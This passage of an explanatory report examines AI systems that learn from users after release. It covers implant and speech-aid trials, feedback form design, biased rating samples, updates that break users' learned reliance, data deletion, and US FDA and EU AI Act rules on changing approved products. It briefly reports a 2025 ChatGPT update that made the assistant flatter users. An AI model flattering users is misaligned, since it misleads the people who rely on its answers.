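The total gain is 25 points. At her present skill, the updates add 10 points, but they would have added only 2 in the first week, before she had learned to produce the signals that the new software relies on. The rest of the gain comes from practice, or from practice and the updates together. Nobody can measure the 62% she would have scored with the updated software in the first week, because that software did not exist then and she can't unlearn a month of practice.

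Researchers can still measure the bottom row by briefly restoring the original software. Suhr and Artzi, and Chen and colleagues, did this in their games, and Fan and colleagues did it in every session. The comparison may still make the updates look better than they are, because her habits now suit the new version. She would need time to readjust to the original before the test.

The man with the speech implant changed how he used it during the trial. He stopped voicing his words and only mouthed them, because this was less tiring, and his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. In copying tests, the decoder got over 99% of words right when he voiced them and 96.5% when he spoke silently. On a graph of accuracy alone, his switch to a faster and less tiring way of speaking would have looked like a fault in the decoder. He also stopped imagining hand movements to move the cursor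 and relied instead on what he called intuition. The participant in Huber and colleagues' study reported that having the app as a fallback gave them the confidence to talk more, which improved their own voice.

Two learners can also get in each other's way. Suppose a cursor drifts 10 degrees to the left. If the user corrects a share a of the error and the device corrects a share b at the same time, the remaining error is

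new error = old error × (1 − a − b).

Suppose a cursor drifts 10 degrees to the left, and both the user and the device correct for it. If each corrects half the error, it disappears. If each corrects all of it, the cursor drifts 10 degrees to the right, and the next round of corrections sends it back to the left. A developer can avoid this by making the device learn slowly or by updating it only at times the user knows about. The cursor decoder for one man's implant, for instance, didn't update during ordinary use. He ran a short calibration game each day, which took about 17 minutes in total with the first decoder and 9 with its replacement.

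### Small samples and help from researchers

Several of these trials had one participant. They produced a lot of data about that person but much less evidence about other people. The speech implant user's 183,060 sentences, for example, leave little doubt that it worked for him. If an aid succeeds for all of n randomly chosen people, the true success rate could still be as low as 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. That is 5% for one person and 47% for the four people who taught UbiHearo a sound. Showing that an aid works for at least 90% of similar people would take 29 successes in a row.

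The participants were not randomly chosen either. The man with the implant could hear normally and still had some movement in his face, and Card and colleagues don't know whether the method would work for someone with no speech movement left. People who volunteer for brain surgery or 92 hours of reading may be unusually willing to give feedback.

Researchers supported most of these systems throughout the trials. The supplement to the implant study lists 29 changes between days 147 and 654, many of them new features or repairs. The equipment, which included four computers, filled a wheeled cart, and the participant's care partners spent about 20 minutes a day setting it up. When the background updates went wrong, researchers were there to find the bug. Without them, he might have noticed only that the system made more mistakes, and been unable to tell whether the cause was a software fault,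 fatigue or the progress of his disease.

One person with late-stage ALS used an implant at home for about seven years without major technical failures, according to the review of brain-computer interfaces. Speech recognition may become independent of research teams sooner than implants do, because it needs only a microphone and a computer. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), a researcher with a speech disability trained and ran a personal recogniser on their own hardware, which kept the recordings there, and wrote instructions for others. Nobody has yet shown how many people without a technical background could do the same, or keep such a system working as their speech changes.

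## Surveys and user studies on what users and developers do after release

In the trials with disabled users, researchers watched the system and fixed the faults they noticed. Users of general assistants usually give feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the developer may never learn what they meant by pressing one. For the assistant to improve, users and developers each have several tasks to do.

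| Stage | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Something goes wrong | Notices the fault and reports it | Provides a way to report it that people can find |
| The report is unclear | Answers a question or supplies the right answer | Asks the question and interprets the reply |
| The assistant changes | Adjusts to the new behaviour | Announces what has changed |
| Afterwards | Checks whether the fault has gone | Tells the user what became of the report |

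Most of the evidence on what users and developers do after release comes from surveys, interviews and product inspections. These studies can show what people notice, misunderstand and say they do, but they rarely follow a problem report through to a change in the model.

### How products ask for feedback

The most detailed recent study, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), is a collaboration between academic researchers and the online marketplace eBay. The researchers inspected 40 products with features that generate text or images. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. The other 32 included ChatGPT, Claude, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and six of eBay's own features. The researchers then asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to rate three products each on eleven criteria, such as how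 easy the feedback form was to find.

Feedback buttons were often hard to find. Some products showed them only when the user hovered over an answer or, on a phone, pressed and held it. Others put them in a menu. The options were also worded for product teams, with labels such as "Being lazy", "overactive refusal" and "UI bug" that mean little to customers. Many forms also gave users no reason to respond, since a line like "your feedback will help improve the model" describes a benefit to the company.

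Some of these faults would also distort what a model learns. A few products accepted praise and complaints on their websites but only complaints on phones. A developer that pooled the two would conclude that phone users were less happy, even though they had no way to submit praise. Nearly all the lists of options covered relevance, accuracy and tone, but only some covered bias or harm, so a lack of reports about bias may only mean that the form didn't list it.

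The sample contained free, popular, English-language products, and the researchers chose it to find design problems, not to count how common they are.

### A test of a better form

Frik and colleagues used these findings to design a prototype. Thumb buttons sat near the AI's output, and pressing one opened a short form. For complaints, the form offered eight preset options and a text box, all optional. A thank-you message then appeared for six seconds with a link to withdraw the feedback.

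Thirteen eBay users, aged 36 to 70, took part in one-hour video interviews. Each watched a clip of an eBay AI feature, imagined a problem with it, such as an inaccurate or offensive answer, and showed the interviewer how they would report the problem.

| Part of the prototype | What participants did or said |
|---|---|
| Thumbs below the answer | Everyone noticed them, but some looked elsewhere to report serious harm or a technical fault |
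| Preset options | Most liked them, but most didn't realise they could choose more than one |
| The option "Unsafe" | Most thought of physical danger, not harassment or bullying |
| "Unsend" link | Many missed it until the interviewer pointed it out |
| Privacy notice | Everyone found it clear, and some said they would not normally read it |

Participants also disagreed about whether the thumbs rated an item or the whole feature, even when the feature had produced only one item. This confusion may help explain why the star ratings eBay collected years earlier had almost no relation to the quality of the translations they were supposed to measure. The new study's participants disliked stars too, and one said a five-point scale had "too many shades of gray".

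The researchers recommend a visible label that names the thing to be rated, six to eight plainly worded options, a text box and a separate route for serious problems. Earlier work supports asking for more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Frik and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2023) in which a model learned more from feedback about particular parts of a system than from feedback about its overall output, and a combination of several kinds of feedback worked best.

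The interviews tested whether people understood the form. Nobody used it for a real complaint and no model learned from it, so the study doesn't show whether more people would respond or whether an assistant would improve. eBay paid for the research, employs two of the four researchers and edited the paper to protect confidential information. However, the outside researchers planned, ran and analysed the interviews. eBay plans to base a new feedback form on the prototype.

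### Who responds and who stays silent

Even a good form collects feedback only from people who choose to use it. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, about six months after the product's launch. They recruited through social media, AI forums and a site that pays people to answer surveys.

| Kind of feedback | Had ever given it | Of those, gave it at least about half the times they used ChatGPT |
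|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 76.0% | 53.3% |
| Comparing a regenerated answer with the first | 62.9% | 47.4% |
| Written comments | 29.0% | 26.4% |

Cooper and Zafiroglu were looking for people who had given feedback, so 84% of their respondents had done so, and the figures in the table are not response rates. The share was probably much lower among ChatGPT users in general, but calculating a true response rate would require the company's own logs. The table does show how steeply participation falls as the effort rises, even among willing people. About a third of the respondents who had never given feedback said they didn't know they could.

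Daily users were more likely than others to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, at about 0.17 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. But more than 70% of the respondents used ChatGPT at least weekly, so the survey had few occasional users for comparison.

Suppose an update makes the shop's AI assistant give much shorter answers. The shop has 1,000 enthusiasts who use the assistant daily and mostly like the change, and 9,000 other customers who mostly don't like it.

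| | Enthusiasts | Other customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Prefer short answers | 700 | 3,600 | 4,300 (43%) |
| Press a button | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| Press thumbs-up for short answers | 140 | 72 | 212 (56%) |

The shop sees 56% approval for a change that 57% of its customers dislike. Collecting ten times as much feedback would still give 56%, but the figure would look more certain. The shop could correct it by weighting each group by its true size, since 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40% = 43%. To do this, it must know who the enthusiasts are and assume that, within each group, customers who press a button have the same tastes as those who don't. That assumption fails if annoyed people press more often.

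If the shop trains on the raw ratings, the imbalance can grow. Some customers who dislike short answers will stop using the assistant, and the enthusiasts will then supply an even larger share of the next batch of ratings.

Averages can also hide a group's preferences even when its members answer readily. Frik and colleagues cite a survey by Kirk and colleagues (2024) in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with 21 language models. The average scores concealed the preferences of minority groups.

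### What users hear back

Only 11.2% of the 152 respondents who had sent written comments to OpenAI (about 17 people) had received any follow-up. Almost half of the 152 neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had dealt with their reason for writing, presumably because they couldn't tell. Nearly all of those who had heard back were satisfied. Some of the eBay participants doubted that anyone would read their reports.

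A company with millions of users can't answer each of them. Frik and colleagues suggest that it thank people and assure them that it takes feedback seriously, even though it is unlikely to follow up individually. SE-ML's *Collect and Incentivize User Feedback from Deployed Models*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, suggests reporting totals, such as the number of translations improved in a month with the help of users' corrections.

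A developer should publish such a total only if it has measured the improvement. eBay's star ratings made no significant difference to its translation model, so a message thanking shoppers for improving the translations would have been inaccurate.

To trace what a user's report achieved, the developer has to know which version of the model it was about. SE-ML recommends storing each piece of feedback with the original request, the answer, the time and the context, so that engineers can match it to a version. These records matter more when the model changes often, because a newer version may have replaced the faulty one before the user complains.

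### Users who compare notes

One user rarely has enough evidence to tell whether an assistant has changed or they have just been unlucky. Suppose an update raises the rate of wrongly refused refunds from 1% to 3%. A customer with 20 conversations can expect 0.2 wrong refusals at the old rate and 0.6 at the new one, so she will probably see none at either rate. If 100 such customers pool their records, they can expect 20 at the old rate and 60 at the new one, a difference they would easily notice.

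Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that ChatGPT's interface discourages collective feedback and discussion, because each person sends a private judgment to the company and never sees anyone else's. About a fifth of their respondents had shared feedback elsewhere, most often on Twitter, Facebook or Reddit. Such public complaints exposed the version of ChatGPT that flattered users in April 2025. They are less useful for measuring how common a fault is, because people with a problem are more likely to post.

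A group can avoid that bias by agreeing on its questions in advance and asking them regularly, whether or not anything seems wrong. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) used this method, although researchers asked the questions. They asked five chatbots the same political questions for 30 days in September and October 2026. On day 15, the judgments of Mistral's chatbot on presidential actions suddenly moved much closer to those of the others, and the average gap fell from 0.85 to 0.51.

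The researchers had not changed their prompts, but their account had moved to Mistral's new interface, which turned the old "Think" mode into a switch and does not show which model is running. A customer would mainly have noticed a renamed option. The study followed one account, but it detected a change that no individual could have established from a few conversations. Ordinary users could copy the method with a shared list of questions.

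### Whether feedback is unpaid work

Companies pay people to compare and rate answers before a model's release. Users who click a thumbs up or down or write a correction do similar work unpaid. Frik and colleagues present user feedback as advantageous because it is cheap and easy to scale. Using categories from earlier research on public participation in AI, they class this feedback as "work" or at best "consultation", neither of which gives users a say in what the system is for.

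The time each person spends giving feedback is worth little, but the total can be large for the company. Cooper and Zafiroglu paid some of their respondents £9 an hour. At that rate, a two-second press of a button is worth half a penny and a comment that takes two minutes to write is worth 30 pence. A million such comments would be worth £300,000. The eBay participants received $50 for an hour of talking about a feedback form, though people who fill in such forms are usually unpaid. OpenAI did offer a reward at ChatGPT's launch, in a competition that gave winners $500 in credits for reports of possible harms.

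However, giving feedback is voluntary and often helps the person who gives it. The man with the speech implant corrected about 50 sentences a day, and his corrections improved a decoder that only he used. Respondents who wrote comments to OpenAI most often said their main reason was to contribute to AI development, so many of them seem to have been glad to help.

Giving feedback most resembles labour when it takes a lot of effort and mostly benefits others, as when an expert corrects a shared assistant that her employer pays for. Paying for every thumbs-up or thumbs-down would be impractical and would attract people who rate for the money. Payment also wouldn't answer Cooper and Zafiroglu's main objection, that when people rate a company's outputs, the company keeps the power to decide which questions to ask. They want a continuing dialogue with the public about what these models are for.

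### Updates that break what users have learned

Users also learn when to rely on an assistant and when to check it, which feedback forms don't record. An update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. A new version is right 98% of the time, but its errors fall on elderly patients, so she may make worse decisions about them.

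The researchers tested this with a game, which they describe in more detail in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, also from 2019. Online workers sorted boxes into defective and sound ones with an AI partner called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned a player 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice lost them 16 cents. Players could also press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

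Players who accepted everything earned nothing on average, because 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. To make money, they had to learn which boxes Marvin got wrong, for example the blue squares, and press "compute" for those. The correct labels were random, so players could learn about Marvin but not how to label the boxes themselves.

Each game had 150 boxes. Halfway through, an update raised the accuracy of Marvin, the AI, to 85%. For one group, Marvin kept making mistakes on the same kind of box. A second group got a compatible update, whose errors were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares only. A third group got an incompatible update, which failed on boxes the old Marvin had handled correctly. The compatible update improved the joint result of player and AI. Players with the incompatible update did worse than they would have done with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they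 had to learn again which boxes Marvin got wrong.

This can eliminate almost all of a player's earnings. A player who knows the old version's errors perfectly accepts Marvin's advice only on the 80% of boxes where it is right, and earns an average of 3.2 cents per box. Now suppose the new version is wrong on 15% of boxes instead of 20%, but all its errors fall on boxes where she trusts it. Until she notices, she accepts right advice on 65% of boxes and wrong advice on 15%, and earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per box.

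Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score. For an old model h₁ and a new model h₂,

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases that both get right) / (cases that h₁ gets right).

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. In the calculation above, C is 65/80, or 0.81. An update with a fairly high score like this can still cause a large loss if wrong advice does much more harm than right advice does good.

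They then trained pairs of simple classifiers on real data, the first in each pair on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. The table shows the results for logistic regression. The middle columns give a standard score on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

| Prediction | Old model | New model | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict will reoffend | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
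| Whether a borrower will fail to repay | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

In the hospital task, the better model got wrong 60% of the cases that the older one had got right. Ordinary training does not take the older model's answers into account, so Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors. If L is the usual loss on an example, the new loss is L when the old model was wrong and (1 + λ)L when it was right, so a larger λ puts more weight on preserving the old model's correct answers. Compatibility rose at first with little loss of accuracy, but further increases reduced accuracy more.

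Later research found further limits to this approach. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that protecting a classifier's old answers can make it worse at newly added categories, which would be a problem for a shop that keeps adding products. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to each user, since two people may rely on different parts of the same system. The benefit varied greatly between users, and a shop whose customers share one model can't give each one a separate update.

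The game exaggerates the effect in one respect, because players knew nothing about the task except what Marvin had taught them, whereas a bookkeeper can look at an invoice and see that the category is wrong. But the players had to adjust to only one update, and users of an evolving system must adjust repeatedly. If every update kept 99% of its predecessor's right answers and none of the lost ones came back, 61% of the original right answers would remain after 50 updates.

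### Learned habits and language models

Researchers have since found the same kind of loss in language models. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of openly available models such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They call an answer that goes from right to wrong a negative flip. The share of the old version's right answers that flip is 1 − C, where C is Bansal and colleagues' measure.

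On one programming test, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, depending on the model, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% of them. Newer versions also got some easy questions wrong that older versions had answered correctly. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 answered "blue whale" and Qwen3 answered "howler monkey". In an arithmetic problem about a teacher with five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, the newer model's answer matches a week with five weekday classes in total, instead of five each day.

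Flips did not occur only on the questions that were hardest for the old version, so a user can't assume the assistant will still get right what it did confidently last month. The researchers looked for warning signs that a developer could calculate for each answer. The new model's own confidence was the most useful sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how far the two versions disagreed helped more often with harder mathematics and code. The researchers suggest sending risky requests back to the old version. A developer would have to keep that version running and use a different sign for each kind of task.

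How much a user loses when a model is updated may also depend on how she words her requests. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query, and counted judgments that matched a human's under the older model but not under the newer one. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, the rate of such judgments was 28.0% with one set of instructions and 11.5% with another. For most of the other model families, the second set did worse. Users therefore can't tell in advance whether instructions they have refined for one version will suit the next.

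Real users seem to change their habits when they switch to a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people in a collection of chat logs who had settled into using GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. The variation in how they expressed themselves differed significantly between the two periods, which the paper suggests may be because a new model restarts a user's exploration. These people chose to switch and knew that they had, a cue that someone whose assistant changes overnight doesn't get.

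An announcement could alert users to a change, and OpenAI promised in 2025 to announce even small updates. But the doctor can't tell from a note about "more natural answers" that she should check her elderly patients. Bansal and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to summarise a model's changes in terms people can understand, and that busy experts won't retrain themselves for every release. A developer could at least say which kinds of request the model now handles most differently, since the shadow tests described earlier already count the changed decisions. If a tool updates every few hours, it may be kinder to users to release the changes together on a date they know.

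### Consent, opting out and deletion

Users can't agree to teach an assistant unless they know they are teaching it. In most of the products Frik and colleagues examined, the feedback form didn't explain what would happen to the feedback, who would see it, or whether the company would attach the whole conversation. "Learn more" links usually led to general policies that rarely mentioned feedback. Some products sent the rating as soon as the user clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and showed the privacy notice afterwards.

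Many of the eBay participants expected their complaint to include the AI's answer and the exchange that led to it. Only two thought of information they had not typed, such as their location or purchase history. When the researchers showed them a switch for sending feedback without a user ID, most weren't very concerned about anonymity, and a few doubted the switch would do anything. Some wanted the company to know who they were so it could reply.

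A single product can also have different rules for conversations and for feedback. Anthropic, for example, stores ratings for longer than conversations, so users need to know what changes when they choose to rate a response. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all describe feedback on their help pages as a way to improve their products, but a user might be happy to let an employee read her complaint and still refuse to let a model train on it.

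Opting out of training normally keeps a user's later conversations out of future updates but does not undo past ones. It also changes which users the assistant learns from. If lawyers and doctors opt out because their conversations are confidential, the model will learn less about legal and medical work, and its developer will see fewer of its mistakes in those fields.

Deleting a conversation removes the record, but the effect of training on it stays in the weights. For example, suppose a model is a single number that starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards the example's value. Ann's example is 10, so the model moves to 5. Ben's is 20, so it moves to 12.5, and it stays there if Ann's conversation is then deleted.

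If Ann now deletes her record, the model is still at 12.5. Subtracting the 5 points that her example added gives 7.5, but a model that had never seen her example would be at 10. The subtraction fails because Ben's example changed a model that Ann's had already changed. A language model has billions of such numbers and learns from far more examples, and the effect of each example depends on all the earlier ones.

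The exact remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before Ann's example and retrain without it. If Ann asks for deletion after a month, the developer would have to repeat every update since, using everybody else's examples from that month. A company that quickly deletes all conversations to protect privacy could not do this, because it would no longer have those examples. Even retraining might leave some of Ann's influence behind, because Ben was talking to an assistant that had learned from her, and his conversation might have gone differently otherwise.

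The remaining influence of most conversations is probably too small to notice. It matters more if the text contained something rare, such as an account number that the model might repeat, or if many people with the same complaint leave at the same time.

A lesson is easier to remove when it is stored in an external memory, or in an adapter that learned from one customer alone. Once the developer has trained shared weights on the conversation, the most it can easily promise is to leave the conversation out of future training. A user would need to know that before she presses the button, because she can't take the lesson back afterwards.

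## Legal documents on products that learn after approval

The developer of an ordinary assistant can usually change it without asking for approval. Stricter rules apply to medical devices and will apply to some other AI systems in the EU. Both sets of rules start with an assessment of one particular product. If that product then learns from its users, it may no longer match the version that passed.

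The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer generally has to apply again to change a device later. If software changed significantly every night, its manufacturer could have to apply 365 times a year. But if manufacturers could change their software freely, the original approval would soon mean very little.

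The US and the EU have adopted similar compromises. The developer describes future changes when the product is first assessed, and changes that stay within that description need no new assessment.

### The US predetermined change control plan

In the US, this description is called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's current guidance is the August 2025 edition of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. Under this guidance, a plan has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The December 2024 edition has the same three parts and describes them in more detail.

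In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make. The FDA recommends including only a small number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. "Improve the model with new data" would be too vague, while "reduce false alarms without losing more than a set amount of sensitivity" could be acceptable. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make updates.

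The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, and test and release each change. The manufacturer has to set the pass mark for each test in advance. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the cause, it must record the failure and not release the change. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will keep test data away from developers, and what it will do if it reuses the same test data, since results become less reliable with reuse.

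The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes. The manufacturer compares the original device with versions that each contain one change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter users shows why the combined effect matters, because each change in it had looked beneficial separately.

The FDA's recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer has to follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

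### Automatic changes and changes for one hospital or patient

The manufacturer must state whether each change will be automatic or manual. Software makes an automatic change by itself, while a manual change needs a person to act, review or decide at some point. The FDA is willing to consider plans with automatic changes but regards them as more complex, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such changes can go.

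The manufacturer must also state whether a change is global, meaning the same on every device, or local, meaning adapted to one hospital or patient. It must explain which local conditions justify a local change. The speech implant that updated its decoder in the background at its user's home would count as both automatic and local.

Local changes are harder to test because each version has fewer patients. Suppose a device detects 90% of emergencies, and a hospital wants to know whether its version has fallen to 85%. Detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance and 80% power would take about 680 emergencies with each version. A hospital with 20 a month would need almost three years to collect them for one version. A manufacturer could pool results from many hospitals, but that would test the updating method and could miss a fault in one hospital's version.

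The FDA also recommends that the device's labelling, which includes the instructions for use, state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the manufacturer should describe what changed, how well the device now performs and what data it used. If a hospital has its own version, the labelling should cover that version. It should not mention planned changes that the device doesn't have yet, because users might rely on them.

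In an appendix, the FDA raises further questions for manufacturers to consider, including whether users can opt out of an update, whether the manufacturer will rerun old patient data through the new version and report differences that matter, and when it would roll back an update.

### A worked example with a patient monitor

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is an intensive care monitor that reads signals such as heart activity, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's.

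The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original monitor detects 90% of unstable episodes and the plan allows a loss of at most 3 points, which puts the limit at 87%. The retrained version detects 268 of 300 test episodes, or 89.3%. It fails because the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 85.8%, is below the limit. If it had detected 893 of 1,000, the lower end would have been 87.4% and the version would have passed, provided that false alarms had also fallen significantly.

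The limit stays at 87% for every later update because the plan measures losses from the original device. This guards against bio-creep, the accumulation of small losses over successive updates. The FDA also recommends testing each new version against the most recent one, but small losses could still undo earlier improvements without any version falling below the original. A manufacturer can prevent this by also comparing each new version with the best one so far.

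Now suppose the retrained model can also predict that a patient will become unstable. This could be very useful, but the manufacturer must submit a new application before advertising it, because the existing plan has no method for testing predictions.

The FDA gives similar pairs of examples for other imaginary devices.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
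| Software that analyses skin lesions | Working with more phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Better settings for patients with one condition, at particular sites | The same improvement, tested against a different standard from the one in the plan |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes and working with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs |

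In the ventilator example, the planned change was acceptable, and the manufacturer needed a new application only because it had tested the change differently than planned. A device must generally keep its intended use, and the FDA expects that it could rarely judge new medical uses in advance. An assistant that learned whatever its users chose to teach it would fit badly into such a plan, because nobody could list its changes or write tests for them beforehand.

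US law also limits how changes to one product can carry over to the next. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes. The updated version can be used only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

### How many devices have plans

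Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices don't use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* that called this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

Exact figures are less reliable. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, cites another company's estimate that 10.2% of new AI device clearances had an authorised plan by 2025. It also puts the FDA's list of AI devices at 1,614 entries in September 2026. Multiplying the two would probably overstate how many listed devices have a plan, since the percentage covers only new clearances and many older devices were cleared before such plans were common.

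Devices that learn automatically seem to be much rarer. Healthcare Dive's coverage of the December 2024 edition of the FDA's advice described the AI devices then on the market as "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt over time. There appears to be no later public count. The number of plans doesn't show how many devices learn automatically, because a manufacturer with a plan may retrain its model in-house and release each new version in fixed form.

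### When a change counts as substantial in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants, and AI in some products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A shop's refund assistant would probably not be high-risk, so it could keep learning without meeting these requirements.

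Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or changes the purpose for which it was assessed. After a substantial modification, the system needs a new assessment.

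*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European think tank CERRE, illustrates the definition with a retailer that buys software for ranking job applicants. The retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not cover them. The retailer could also legally become the provider of the changed system, with all of a provider's duties.

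Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software on the latest year's applications, which could slightly change its accuracy for different groups. It might use a setting supplied by the vendor to lower the score applicants need to be shortlisted. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. CERRE lists further training on human feedback among the changes that can alter a system's risks, so learning from users can be hard to classify too.

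### Changes that the provider fixed in advance

Under Article 43(4), a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. CERRE interprets this exception as covering learning from user interactions, as long as the results stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

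A provider can specify in advance how a system will learn and what limits it must stay within, even though it can't know exactly what the system will learn. Suppose the provider of the hiring software plans to retrain it every month. It commits to an accuracy of at least 88%, and to a difference of no more than 3 points between the rates at which qualified men and qualified women miss the shortlist. In the fifth month, accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, but the difference grows to 5 points. The new version is more accurate overall but exceeds the limit on the difference, so the provider should hold it back or have it assessed again.

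The provider has some freedom in choosing these limits. CERRE points out that a broad initial assessment takes more work at the start but allows more changes later. If the limits are too broad, though, the assessment guarantees little about the version in use. The EU also has less outside control than the US, where the FDA reviews every plan. For most of the listed purposes, including hiring, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, though medical devices often need a check by an independent body.

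### Feedback loops and monitoring

Article 15(4) requires the provider of a system that keeps learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The provider must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

A loop could form if the hiring software learns from the job performance of people the retailer hires. Suppose it gives low scores to applicants with career breaks. The retailer will then rarely hire them, and the software will get almost no evidence that they could do the job well. The retailer could reduce the problem by having people review some randomly chosen low-scoring applicants without seeing the scores. The article doesn't prescribe any method, and it sets no numerical limit on bias.

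Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for monitoring them after release. Providers must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and use it to check that the system still meets the requirements. Where relevant, they must also examine how it interacts with other AI systems. This gives providers a legal reason to look for missing outcomes, but it doesn't make those outcomes easier to obtain, so the retailer still won't know how well the people it rejected would have performed in the job.

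### New dates and missing guidelines

The European Parliament and Council postponed these requirements in the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law of 8 July 2026 that amends the AI Act, because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready in time. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

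| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI for listed purposes, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

When CERRE published its paper in June 2026, the European Commission had released draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but not its promised guidelines on substantial modification. Providers therefore had the definition in Article 3(23) but no official examples to help them distinguish a substantial modification from a routine update.

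CERRE recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, and that routine updates normally remain exempt. It also suggests considering a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, which would address bio-creep.

Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper. CERRE says that its reports are academically independent and that these companies are not responsible for the contents. Still, technology companies would benefit from the paper's recommendation to exempt routine updates, which is a reason to judge it by its arguments. The paper also suggests a check on accumulated changes, which would be less convenient for them.

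### A permitted update that disrupts other systems

CERRE's most useful example is an imaginary hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. Each has passed its own assessment.

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery.
- System B recommends doses of anaesthetic and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches for signs that a patient is getting worse after surgery. It raises the alarm sooner for patients with a high rating from A, and later for the rest, so that staff don't get too many alarms.
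- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of C's estimates.

A's vendor retrains its model on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor planned this change in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C were designed and tested with A's old ratings and may not work well with the new ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could harm patients. Suppose A rated 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk before the update and rates only 120 that way after it. The other 80 had been rated too high, and their new ratings are more accurate. Twenty of these 80 get worse after surgery. C would have given an early warning for 18 of them on its sensitive setting, but gives one for only 15 on its less sensitive setting. Three more patients go without an early warning, although A has improved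 and nobody has changed C. D may also make worse decisions about beds, because it relies on C.

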